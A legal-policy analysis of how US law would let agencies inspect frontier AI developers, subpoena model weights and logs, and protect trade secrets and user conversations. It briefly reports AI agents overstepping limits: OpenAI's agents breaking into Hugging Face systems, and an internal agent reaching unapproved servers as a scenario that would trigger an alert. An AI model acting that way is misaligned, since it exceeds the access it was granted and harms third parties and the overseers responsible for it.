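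Other jurisdictions' laws add little for now to the case that frontier AI development is a closely regulated industry. Only a few states regulate frontier developers specifically, whereas 38 states had statutes like the one in *Burger*. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would also limit state laws in ways that stop a wider consensus from forming. This might not matter if the bill passed, because comprehensive federal regulation can make an industry closely regulated without state laws.

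The government's best evidence that AI is a closely regulated industry concerns danger. In *Patel*, the Court said that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to the public. An AI developer could not easily say the same about its own work after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But danger does not settle the question, since the Court required warrants in *Barlow's* even though many of the workplaces there were dangerous. The Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat danger as one factor, while the Eighth seems to require it.

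A developer could add that most AI is harmless, since the same industry makes translation tools and photo editors. This argument probably helps the government if it defines the regulated industry narrowly. In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Co. v. Department of Commerce* (2023), the Fifth Circuit refused to treat charter boats, which take paying passengers fishing, as part of the general fishing industry, and it warned against defining an industry too broadly. By the same reasoning, Congress should not try to treat all "AI" or "software" as a closely regulated industry, but it might succeed with the few companies that train the largest models.

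Notice is the reason for the exception. A gun dealer who takes a licence knows that it brings inspections, whereas today's AI companies entered a trade that needed no licence. Voluntary testing does not give them that notice, because an arrangement that depends on a company's permission suggests that the company can refuse. Congress could give notice later, as it did with stone quarries, and developers that continued after the law took effect would be much like the quarry owner in *Dewey*. They could fairly object that they had no real choice because they had already spent billions of dollars, but the quarry owner also had a business to lose.

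A court today would probably hold that AI development is not closely regulated. If Congress passed a law like the FRONTIER Act, the question could go either way for the largest developers, and a court might well accept the comparison with nuclear power.

### Testing the FRONTIER Act's access clause

An IVO, the private auditor licensed under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would probably be a state agent. If so, the bill's access clause has to satisfy *Burger* or *Patel*. Under *Burger*, the government would first have to show that the largest developers are closely regulated.

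Preventing catastrophes is plainly a substantial interest. Hartz also expects some reason to think regulating the particular trade will serve that interest, and the Hugging Face attack would help show this.

The government would find it harder to show that warrants would defeat the bill's purpose, because the bill does not rely on surprise. The developer hires the IVO, knows that a report is due at least every six months, and gives access when the IVO asks. An agency that gives this much warning can hardly argue that a few more days for a hearing would ruin the inspection. The government does have a better argument for surprise than Kansas had, since an AI company can delete a log in seconds, while a kennel owner cannot quickly cure a mistreated dog.

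Courts also want evidence from experience. At the Kansas trial, the state admitted that it had never used its power to seek a warrant for a routine inspection, and that no kennel had refused an inspection since 2018. AI developers have similarly tended to give government testers access when asked. A developer could argue that warrants would therefore rarely be needed and would not burden the agency much.

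The clause has some of the limits needed in a substitute for a warrant but lacks others. The bill names the companies it covers and sets a minimum frequency, as the mining law did. It also limits access to what is "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. But an assessment covers a company's governance, its monitoring and its handling of every catastrophic risk, so an IVO could find a reason to read almost anything. The bill does not limit the hours of access or the number of requests, and ad hoc assessments can come at any time. The clause restrains an IVO more than the hotel ordinance restrained the police, who could ask for any reason, but less than the junkyard law restrained its inspectors.

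If the developers are not closely regulated, the bill has to provide precompliance review, and no provision clearly does. Several come near it:

| Provision | What it reviews or allows | Why it does not meet *Patel* |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5(e)(2), security protocols | The developer may set reasonable rules to protect trade secrets | Nobody is named to decide whether a rule is reasonable before fines start |
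| Section 5(e)(3), limits on access | The IVO describes any limits in its report | The report records the dispute without resolving it |
| Section 5(j)(2), redaction disputes | The Under Secretary reviews what the developer removed from a public report | The IVO has already seen the material |
| Section 5(p)(2), civil penalties | The Attorney General must sue to collect a fine | The court decides after fines have built up |
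| Section 8(j) and (k), emergency orders | A hearing, then a court, can review an order suspending a model | They do not cover requests for access |

The government's best answer is that a developer would pay nothing until a judge had heard its objections in the lawsuit over penalties. In *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994), the Supreme Court saw no constitutional problem with daily fines for mine operators, because the fines became payable only after full review. But that case did not involve a search, and in *Patel* the Court wanted review before a business "faces penalties for failing to comply". A developer that spent six months in court over one request could owe about $180 million if it lost, and few companies would take that risk over a disputed folder.

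A developer could sue first and ask a judge to declare a request unlawful. The bill restricts such suits for emergency orders but not for access requests. But the fines would keep growing during the suit unless the judge paused them. *Patel* also lets businesses challenge an inspection law as written, so a developer might challenge the clause before any IVO had used it.

The Under Secretary could probably fix the clause by regulation. Section 3(c)(6) allows any rules reasonably necessary to run the IVO system, and the developer's duty is to give "timely" access. A rule could define access as timely if the developer gives it promptly after a neutral official rules on its objection. A developer that objected in good faith would then not violate the statute while waiting for the ruling. Congress could do the same more securely by adding two or three sentences to the bill.

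### When the inspection never ends

The access clause covers "ongoing monitoring" as well as assessments, so an IVO might ask for a permanent feed of operational logs. The Supreme Court's inspection cases all involved officials who came to a place, looked at particular things and left. Lower courts have begun to decide cases in which a device monitors continuously.

Maine requires lobster boats with federal permits to carry a GPS tracker that reports their position every minute they are in the water. Frank Thompson, a lobsterman, sued. Maine accepted that the tracking was a search, and the lobstermen accepted that their industry was closely regulated, according to the state's Supreme Court filing, *Brief in Opposition* (Frey, Wright and Dafoe, 2026). The dispute was therefore mainly about whether the rule met *Burger*'s conditions. The First Circuit upheld the rule in *Thompson v. Wilson*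 (2025), calling the searches "minimally intrusive" and clear in timing and scope (quoted in Kolb Noyes, 2025, *Court sides with government regulators over tracking commercial lobster boats*).

The court's reasons matter for AI. Lobstermen may haul traps at any hour, so inspections during business hours alone would not be enough. The tracker records only time and position. It runs automatically on every boat, so officials do not choose whom to watch.

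Shapiro and Burrus (2026), in *Brief of the Manhattan Institute as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner*, dispute each of these reasons. They argue that *Burger* allows inspections but not surveillance, because every search the Supreme Court has upheld under it was a separate event limited in time, place and scope. A boat's positions over months reveal far more than a single position does, and the tracker keeps reporting when the owner takes the boat out for pleasure. In their view, automation removes an official's discretion about when to search only because the search never stops. They also worry that the same reasoning would allow constant tracking in any regulated trade where a suitable device exists. This is an advocacy brief, but its account of the older cases is fair, and the First Circuit had to stretch those cases to reach its result.

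The Supreme Court declined to hear Thompson's appeal on October 5, 2026 (Associated Press, *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*). Maine can therefore keep tracking about 1,200 lobstermen, and the First Circuit's ruling still binds federal trial courts in that circuit, which covers most of New England. Declining a case does not endorse the ruling below. Still, the justices had recently told two lower courts to reconsider convictions in light of *Chatrie*, their decision on phone location data (Quinlan, 2026, *High Court Remands Geofencing Cases In Wake Of New Rules*), and they did not do the same for Thompson.

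The Fifth Circuit, however, reversed a ruling for the government in *Mexican Gulf Fishing*, which concerned a similar GPS requirement for charter boats. The court thought the requirement appeared to be a search and held that charter fishing was not closely regulated. Much of the difference between the two cases comes from the lobstermen's concession, which an AI developer would be unwise to repeat.

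*Wheely v. City of New York* concerns trip records instead of a tracking device. New York City requires companies that arrange car rides to report each trip's time, driver and location. Wheely, a ride company that promotes its privacy, sued before starting service there. Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026) reports that a trial judge ruled for the city on April 10, 2026. According to the Cato Institute's *Wheely v. City of New York*, the judge found the industry closely regulated and upheld the rules as an administrative search. Companies must send the records every month for as long as they operate in the city, which keeps them in a central database.

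Wheely appealed to the Second Circuit, where the Cato Institute and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed briefs supporting the company. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York* (2026). A ruling for the city would help any agency that wanted regular data from AI developers, though New York has regulated taxis and hired cars for much longer than anyone has regulated AI.

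Even if *Thompson* is right, it would not support a live feed of everything in a developer's logs. Operational logs can show what staff typed, which experiments failed and how the company trains its models, which is much more revealing than a boat's position. An automatic report of a few fixed measurements would be easier to defend. A developer might have to report how much computing power each training run used, or send an alert when an internal agent connected to an unapproved outside server. Such a system would apply equally to every covered company, and no official would choose what to read. The agency could use an alert to justify a specific inspection.

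### Evaluators who stay in the building

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, proposes that a few people from an outside organisation always be present at each leading lab. They would read its Slack messages and logs, eat in its cafeteria and ask to speak to its executives. He argues that overseers should watch the company as well as its products, because the most dangerous decisions, such as how to set up a training run, may come long before there is a finished model to test.

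Leicht prefers private evaluators to officials because the evaluators have the expertise, could work for whichever department ends up in charge of AI, and already have the trust of lab staff. He expects that a Slack channel would go quiet if officials from the National Security Agency joined it. He also thinks putting officials inside private companies would be too intrusive, and sees evaluators as a layer of separation between the government and the labs.

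He would like Congress to pass a law but doubts that it will act in time. In the meantime, the White House would announce that it wanted this arrangement and call a company when it had a concern. He concedes that this is not quite constitutional but expects companies to comply anyway. They may, but access that they grant because they fear the White House is open to the same arguments about coerced consent that the export controls on Anthropic have already raised.

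Leicht's layer of separation would probably not help the government in court either. Evaluators who look into something because the White House asked would be state agents under *Skinner*, the railway testing case. Their search would then have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, and Shapiro and Burrus's objection would be even stronger here than it was for the lobster boats. The First Circuit relied on the fact that the device collected one narrow kind of data and left no one any discretion, whereas an evaluator with a desk and a Slack account can read almost anything and chooses what to read.

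The problem Leicht describes is still real. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack came too late to query the main model, and an inspector who visited twice a year could easily miss an entire training run. Leicht could also argue that the limits in *Burger* exist so that businesses know what to expect, and that a permanent inspector's presence would be predictable.

That answer covers notice but not scope. Congress could deal with scope by treating presence and access separately. A statute could give evaluators a permanent office and let them attend certain safety meetings and see a defined set of monitoring results. For anything else, such as private messages or the details of a training method, they would make a written request that the company could contest. This would be slower than Leicht wants, but evaluators would already know the people and systems involved, so they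 could make precise requests.

Leicht admits that evaluators who spend years with a company may grow too friendly with it. He suggests rotating them and using more than one evaluating organisation, but thinks the government would still need some of its own staff to oversee them.

### Nuclear plants, banks and chemical factories

US law already provides for permanent inspectors in some industries and for short, intrusive visits in others.

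| Industry | Who inspects | What they can see | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff based at each plant | What a regular plant employee can reach, subject to security and safety checks | Fines or action against the plant's licence |
| National banks | Federal examiners, with permanent teams at the largest banks | All the bank's affairs; they can question officers under oath | Orders, fines or action against the bank's charter |
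| Chemicals covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention | International inspectors with US escorts, on short visits | Things relevant to the treaty, but generally not financial, pricing, personnel or research data | The government needs a warrant |

Nuclear power is the closest model for Leicht's proposal. Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulations require a plant to give resident inspectors free office space and "immediate unfettered access", and forbid it to warn staff that an inspector has arrived. The commission has generally limited how long inspectors stay at one plant, to keep them from becoming too close to the company. But every operator needs a federal licence before it can run a reactor, and inspectors check plants against detailed safety rules. An evaluator at an AI company would have far fewer agreed standards to apply.

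Anthropic chose banks as the comparison for METR's team. Federal examiners have inspected national banks since the 1860s, so banking has the long history of inspection that AI lacks. Banks also receive a charter and insured deposits in return for supervision. Federal law lets a bank show its regulator confidential legal advice without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else. A similar rule might make AI companies more willing to share such advice with an official inspector.

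The Supreme Court's list of four closely regulated industries does not include nuclear power or banking, though a court would very probably accept both. Their resident inspectors show that a long-term presence is workable, but not that Congress could send permanent inspectors into an industry it has barely begun to regulate.

The chemical weapons procedure depends much less on an industry's history. Congress created it in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 because the treaty obliged the United States to admit international inspectors to private factories. The government must first ask for the owner's consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, a US official applies to a judge for an administrative warrant, normally without the company present. The official's sworn statement must explain why the treaty covers the site, how the inspectors selected it, what they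 will examine and when they will come. The statute follows the approach in *Camara* and includes the general standards in its text.

A challenge inspection is different because another country requests it on suspicion of a violation. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. Congress also kept employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies out of the visiting teams, so that a treaty inspection would not become a general search for violations. A company can sue the United States if the inspectors' misuse of confidential business information causes it a loss.

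Much of this would transfer well to AI, where companies have similar fears about trade secrets, but the rule for challenge inspections would not. After an AI incident, an agency may have good reason to look at a model but no evidence that the company committed a crime. An administrative warrant based on the incident itself would fit better.

### An inspection procedure for AI

Congress could combine these models into a procedure that should satisfy *Patel* even if courts never hold that AI is a closely regulated industry. The time limits here are suggestions.

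1. **Coverage.** The statute identifies developers by size and requires one scheduled inspection a year, with another after any serious incident. Officials cannot single out a company for other reasons.
2. **Written demand.** The agency states the question it wants to answer and lists the model versions, systems, dates and staff it needs. It explains why a less intrusive method, such as testing the model's outputs, would not be enough.
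3. **Preservation.** As soon as the demand arrives, the developer must stop deleting the listed material and keep a copy of each listed model. It also sends the agency hashes of the files, which would reveal any later change without revealing the contents.
4. **Objection.** The developer has five business days to object to a judge or to an independent official outside the agency, with a technical adviser available. The reviewer decides within ten days. The developer hands over anything it does not dispute in the meantime.
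5. **Penalties.** Fines start only if the developer disobeys the reviewer's decision, and a court can pause them during an appeal.
6. **Warrant without notice.** If the agency has reason to think that a developer would destroy evidence, it can ask a judge for an administrative warrant before sending any demand.
7. **Emergency.** If people are in immediate danger, inspectors can look at what they need to stop it, and must justify the search to a judge within two days.
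8. **The visit.** Inspectors keep a record of everything they open and need a new demand to go further. If they begin looking for evidence of a crime, they stop and get an ordinary search warrant.
9. **Afterwards.** The agency returns or deletes its copies by a fixed date, unless a judge lets it keep them.

In the hypothetical case, the agency would demand a named model's activations on a set of test questions and thirty days of operational logs. The developer might accept the tests but object to the thirty days, arguing that ten days of logs would cover the incident. The reviewer could allow the ten days at once and tell the agency to come back if those logs pointed to something earlier. Users' conversations would need separate treatment, because users have interests that the developer may not defend.

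The obvious drawback is delay, since a dispute could take three weeks and AI companies can do a great deal in that time. Preservation keeps most of the evidence safe, but it does not stop a dangerous model from running. An agency worried about that needs the power to suspend the model, such as through the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, and a faster inspection would be a poor substitute. Under the July text, the Under Secretary could put the written demand, the objection and the delayed penalties into regulations, but Congress would probably have to write the warrant provisions itself.

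## Orders to hand over code, weights and records

An agency can order a company to find and hand over code, weights or records, usually with an administrative subpoena, instead of sending inspectors into the company's offices or systems. A company that objects can usually refuse and wait for the agency to ask a court to enforce the order. This gives the company the precompliance review that *Patel* requires for many inspections. Partly for that reason, courts let agencies issue these orders on much weaker grounds than a search warrant requires.

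The agency has to rely on the company's own search, which can miss things, as OpenAI's first search for the Hugging Face investigators did. An order to produce also generally covers only what already exists. In the invented case, the thirty days of logs already exist and the developer could copy them, but the activations will not exist until someone runs the agency's test questions through the model. To get the activations, the agency would need either the power to require tests or a copy of the weights to run the tests itself.

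### What a court would ask

In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), federal labour officials had subpoenaed two newspaper publishers' records to check whether they were breaking the law on wages and hours. The publishers said the law did not apply to them and wanted a court to settle that before they handed anything over. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It saw "no question of actual search and seizure", because no official had tried to enter the publishers' premises and a judge had heard their objections. The officials did not have to prove that the law covered the publishers, since that was part of what they were investigating. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not defeat a subpoena by insisting that its model was too small for a statute to cover.

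Courts still judge agency demands for information by the test in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, had ordered salt producers to stop certain pricing practices. It demanded detailed new reports a little over four years after the producers reported that they had complied, though it had no evidence of a violation. The Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion, or just to assure itself that a company is obeying the law. Under the test, the demand must be within the agency's authority, must not be too indefinite, and must seek reasonably relevant information.

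A demand for a full copy of a model's weights would be definite enough, because it names one set of files. Its relevance would depend on the agency's question. The weights would not help an agency find out whether a developer had run the tests it promised. They would clearly be relevant to whether the model could attack a power grid, even if tests on the developer's own servers would reveal much the same. Courts do not usually make an agency choose the least intrusive way of getting relevant information. The developer would have to show that handing over the weights was unreasonable, and offering another way to answer the agency's question would help.

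One of the salt companies had warned that if the FTC won, it could make carmakers file actual cars with their reports. The Court replied that the FTC's power stopped "considerably short" of that. A developer could argue that its weights, like the cars, are its product and not a record about it. The agency would answer that weights are an electronic file, and that a developer who hands over a copy still has a working model. No court appears to have decided this question for a frontier model.

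The salt companies lost partly because they had denied that the FTC could issue any such order and had never asked it to narrow this one. A developer should therefore first ask the agency to accept less, such as supervised tests, and keep a record of the answer. The companies also feared that fines would build up before they could get a hearing. The Court did not decide that issue, but suggested that judges might intervene if an agency let fines grow while avoiding court review.

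### Which agencies could demand the weights

CAISSI has no power to compel disclosure. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, where CAISSI began, can set voluntary standards but cannot enforce them. Other parts of the government have powers that might apply to AI developers, although Congress wrote none of them for testing AI models.

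| Power | What it reaches | Main obstacle to getting weights |
|---|---|---|
| FTC orders for special reports | Written reports and answers about a company's business and practices | A copy of a model is hard to describe as a report |
| FTC civil investigative demands | Documents and electronic files relevant to a suspected violation | The investigation must concern consumer protection or competition |
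| Commerce Department export enforcement | Records relevant to export controls | Weights reveal little about who has received a model |
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Information needed to administer the Act or study the defence industry | The demand must serve those purposes |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Priority for defence orders, and control over scarce supplies | Suppliers can generally reject orders for things they do not sell |

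The FTC has already used its power to require special reports from AI companies. In January 2024, it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. In September 2025, it sent orders to seven companies about chatbots that act as companions. Neither inquiry was about obtaining model weights.

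A civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena, would be a better way to obtain weights. If a developer advertised that its model could not help anyone make explosives, the FTC could investigate whether that claim was deceptive, and the model itself would be relevant evidence. The FTC would have more trouble demanding the weights for a general study of biological weapons, because the link to consumer protection would be weak.

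The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct industry for national defence. Presidents have also used it for baby formula and electricity supplies in California, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) criticises administrations of both parties for stretching the meaning of national defence. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on Title VII to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests. Developers also had to report who held their models' weights and how the weights were protected, but did not have to hand over copies. President Trump repealed the order in 2025.

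In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic during their contract dispute. He wanted the military to use Claude without Anthropic's restrictions, not to inspect the model. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026), thought Hegseth probably meant Title I, and called this an enormous escalation from Biden's use of Title VII. He added that Biden's order makes it harder to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, but does not make every demand lawful. Congress had extended the Act only through September 2026, so an agency relying on it now would first have to show that it had been renewed.

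### Why an executive order alone is not enough

An executive order can tell agencies how to use their existing powers, but it cannot by itself require a private company to hand over its weights. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's order to seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

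Mark and Scher argue that any federal scheme to control frontier AI needs a clear new statute. They rely mainly on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to show clear authority from Congress before deciding matters of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. Two years later, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Mark and Scher think the Defense Production Act is too weak a basis for licensing models, because its purpose is to increase the supply of critical goods. They also doubt that weights count as a scarce material, since anyone who has them can copy them.

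The government has a fair reply if it wants only information. Mark and Scher are mostly concerned with rules that would block the release of models or classify research, and they accept that a generous reading of the Act might let officials demand reports on large training runs. A subpoena for one model after one incident would not reorganise an industry. The salt companies also argued that the FTC had never used its power in that way, and the Court answered that an agency does not lose a power by leaving it unused. Judges today are more suspicious of novel uses of old statutes, especially when the stakes are high. A standing rule requiring every frontier developer to deposit its weights with the government would probably need a new statute.

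Another weakness of the August 2026 testing framework is that officials had still not published it in October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Federal law generally prevents agencies from enforcing procedures they should have published but did not, unless the company actually knew about them. The government might argue that the companies it briefed knew the terms, but any other developer could object.

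Developers may also invoke the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Mark and Scher think it probably covers the algorithms used to train and run a model, because engineers write them partly to communicate with one another. It probably doesn't cover weights, they think, because weights instruct a machine and nobody can read them as an expression of ideas. Their main precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about encryption software, which does not bind courts today. Critics could reply that a language model's whole function is to produce language, so its working parts are inseparable from its speech.

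Even if the critics are right about weights, an order to show the weights to an agency in confidence does not restrict what a developer can say. The publishers in *Oklahoma Press* also made a First Amendment argument, and lost because the wage law treated newspapers like other businesses. A developer would have a much stronger case if officials demanded its weights because they disliked its model's political answers.

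### The fight over traders' source code

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates futures markets, has already tried to get access to companies' source code without a subpoena. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date, and software places a large share of the orders for them. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, prices fell and recovered very quickly, and investigators found that interactions between automated programs could make such disruptions worse. In 2012, a coding error cost Knight Capital, a securities trading firm, more than $460 million.

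In December 2015, the CFTC unanimously proposed Regulation Automated Trading, known as Regulation AT. Covered firms would have to keep copies of all the code they used for trading, along with a record of who had changed it, when and why. Officials would be able to inspect the code under the same rule that applied to the firms' other business records.

The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) describes the response to the proposed source code provisions. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called them the most important part of the proposal. It said that without the code, regulators would have to reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone. Many firms feared that hackers would steal code from government computers, and some thought the rule unconstitutional. Others said that officials would not understand the code, or that code could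 not explain a failure without logs of what the software had done. Investigators of AI incidents need logs for the same reason.

The CFTC said some critics had misunderstood it, because it had never planned to collect everyone's code in one place, but in November 2016 it proposed a revised rule. The commissioners would have to approve each demand, either as a subpoena in an investigation or as a "special call" when staff were monitoring the market. Firms would have to keep their code, and any log files they produced, for five years. Staff could choose to examine the code at the firm's offices or on computers with no network connection.

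The CFTC passed the revision by two votes to one (FIA, 2016). In his dissent, Commissioner Giancarlo (2016) accepted that the CFTC could already get source code with a subpoena, but objected that a special call would give the owner no chance to contest the scope, timing or manner of the demand. He said it would not save time either, since both routes needed a vote of the commissioners. He also warned that market monitors could pass the code to enforcement staff, and that foreign governments, including China's, would copy the rule.

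Trading firms had good reason to want an outsider to check each CFTC demand for their source code. A vote by the agency that wants the code is not neutral review, and *Flash crash fears subvert trade secret protection of source code* (Crowell Trade Secrets Trends, 2016) describes the code as usually a firm's most valuable asset. The CFTC's best counterargument was that registered firms already had to open their books to it, and that monitoring a market is different from investigating a crime.

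Giancarlo became the CFTC's chairman in 2017, and the rule never took effect. In June 2020, under his successor, the commissioners voted three to two to withdraw it. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) says the agency would not pursue rules forcing traders to reveal source code without a subpoena. Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the earlier plan "likely unconstitutional". Rostin Behnam, who dissented, thought objections to a few ideas did not justify abandoning the rest. Dan Berkovitz, who also dissented, conceded that parts of the plan "may have been a bridge too far" but valued its controls on trading risk.

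No court ruled on Regulation AT, so its withdrawal does not show that such a rule would be unlawful. The CFTC kept its subpoena power throughout the more than four years it spent on the proposal, and getting source code without a subpoena would have saved it very little work.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would settle the question of authority. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced it on September 29, 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act.

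Under the bill, developers would have to take part and provide, on request, whatever was "necessary to carry out the program". This may include a system's code, training data, weights and details of its design. Nobody could release a covered system without complying, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

The department would run classified tests. In some, it would try to defeat a model's safeguards with attacks at least as strong as those expected in the real world. Where feasible, it would also arrange independent assessments. Each developer would get a report on the risks found in its system. The department would propose longer-term forms of oversight, which could include nationalisation if superintelligent AI seemed likely. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

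Blumenthal said companies had rushed unsafe products to market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In the same article, Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, says that testing before release is important but not enough, and that governments also need reports of what goes wrong afterwards.

The bill gives the department a clear right to ask for weights, but it has no procedure for contesting a request, no rules on protecting trade secrets and no date for returning the files. A developer could argue in court that a particular dataset was not "necessary", but the daily fines might already be accruing. The ban on release would make the dispute more expensive, since a developer that wrongly withheld one dataset could not lawfully release its model. Congress could fix much of this by requiring the department to use subpoenas and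 delaying any penalty until a court had ruled.

The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, and PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, still lists it there. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

### Trade secrets and the duty to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Monsanto*, the pesticide case, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on the law in force when it submitted its data. Between 1972 and 1978, the pesticide statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets. If the government broke that guarantee by publishing the data or using it to assess a rival's product, it might have to pay. Monsanto had no such claim over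 data it submitted after 1978, because by then the statute laid out how the government could use and disclose it.

A developer that gave an agency its weights in confidence would therefore probably have no claim just because the agency held a copy. It would have a strong claim if the agency promised to use the weights only for safety tests and then gave them to a competitor. It could also object if the agency kept the model and used it for its own office work without paying. The compensation for a frontier model could be very large. *Monsanto* also suggests that the developer would usually have to seek payment after a disclosure and could not count on a court to stop it.

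Congress could reduce the government's potential liability to developers by stating in advance who may see the weights. But after *Horne*, the raisin case, declaring by statute that developers' secrets are no longer secret would not necessarily remove the government's duty to pay.

Entry into a building raises the separate question of whether the government has taken property and must pay for it. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California rule that required farms to admit union organisers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held that the rule took the farms' right to keep people out, so the state had to pay. It made an exception for reasonable health and safety inspections attached to a permit, licence or registration. It also said that a search that satisfies the Fourth Amendment does not take property.

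An order to hand over code, weights or records doesn't let anyone onto a developer's premises, so *Cedar Point* has little bearing on it. The case matters more for evaluators who would stay inside a lab. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to register, and the government could describe its auditors' visits as safety inspections attached to that registration. That argument would be harder to make if the evaluators could go anywhere and stay permanently, because the exception in *Cedar Point* covers only reasonable inspections.

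### Keeping the material confidential

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' secrets without legal authority. Violators can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year. The Act does not clearly cover most outside contractors, so an agency that gives weights to an evaluator needs to write equivalent confidentiality duties into the contract. The same would be true of auditors licensed under the FRONTIER Act, unless the statute or regulations imposed those duties on them.

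Competitors might also ask for the files under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public access to agency records. One exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the exemption applies at least where a company keeps the information private and the government has promised to do the same. Closed weights should easily qualify if the agency makes that promise in writing. Disputes are more likely over test results, especially if the developer has already published some of them.

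FOIA exemptions generally let an agency withhold information but do not require it to. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company cannot sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act, but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release the company's records. Agencies usually have to notify the company before releasing them, so a developer should mark its files as confidential when it submits them.

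### If someone steals the government's copy

Laws against disclosure do little to stop a foreign intelligence service. Every new copy of the weights gives thieves another target, and the agency's security may be worse than the developer's. Giancarlo pointed to the theft of 21.5 million personnel records from the federal Office of Personnel Management, and to a retired banking regulator who had downloaded thousands of files onto two thumb drives that he could no longer find. Contractors also add risk. In December 2024, the Treasury Department said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had reached its workstations through a key stolen from a software supplier.

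Developers are not perfectly secure either. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat securing frontier labs as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to the companies. On that view, the government's own demands should not make theft easier. An intelligence agency with classified systems might protect weights better than a start-up, but a small evaluator with an ordinary office network probably would not.

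Most tests can run on the developer's own servers, or perhaps eventually in secure enclaves, without the agency holding a copy of the model. If an agency needs a copy, perhaps because it suspects the developer of substituting a different model, it could keep the copy on an isolated computer and record who uses it.

A developer whose weights leaked from an agency would struggle to recover its losses. A hacker's theft is not normally a government taking, and federal law blocks many negligence claims over officials' policy choices, which could include decisions about security. Congress could give developers a specific right to compensation, as it did for companies that lose confidential information through chemical weapons inspections. The risk of owing a very large sum might also make an agency consider more carefully whether it needs the weights.

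## Government access to user conversations and other logs

A developer owns its code and weights, but other people wrote much of what is in its logs. Users ask chatbots about their health, relationships and legal problems, often in great detail. *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations* (Levenson, 2026) describes how investigators use these conversations to show a suspect's state of mind. In a Florida case from April 2026, prosecutors allege that a man asked ChatGPT what would happen if someone put a human in a black rubbish bag and threw it in a dumpster. Two students went missing days later, and prosecutors have charged him with murdering them.

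A developer can let an evaluator examine its weights, but it may not be able to waive its users' rights. In *Stoner*, a hotel clerk could not consent to a search of a guest's room. Users could argue that a developer likewise cannot consent when an agency asks to read their conversations.

### Whose information is in a log

Operational logs mostly record the developer's own business, so the developer can usually decide who sees them. But they can also contain information from users and other outsiders:

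- A customer reports a dangerous answer, and an internal agent opens the conversation to find the fault. The agent's log may then include the whole conversation.
- A safety filter blocks a request and records the user's words along with its decision.
- An agent breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, and that company's files end up in the agent's log.

An agency that asks only for "operational logs" could therefore receive private conversations. The developer could replace any text that came from outside with a marker before the evaluator opens the logs, and keep the original in case the agency requests it separately. In the invented case, the evaluator could probably still see which systems an agent had contacted and which commands it had run.

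### From bank records to phone locations

The main obstacle for users has been the third-party doctrine, the rule that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a business. The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976; not the 2020 case about Google's image scanning), the Court held that a customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips held by his bank, because he had taken the risk that the bank would show them to the government. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials.

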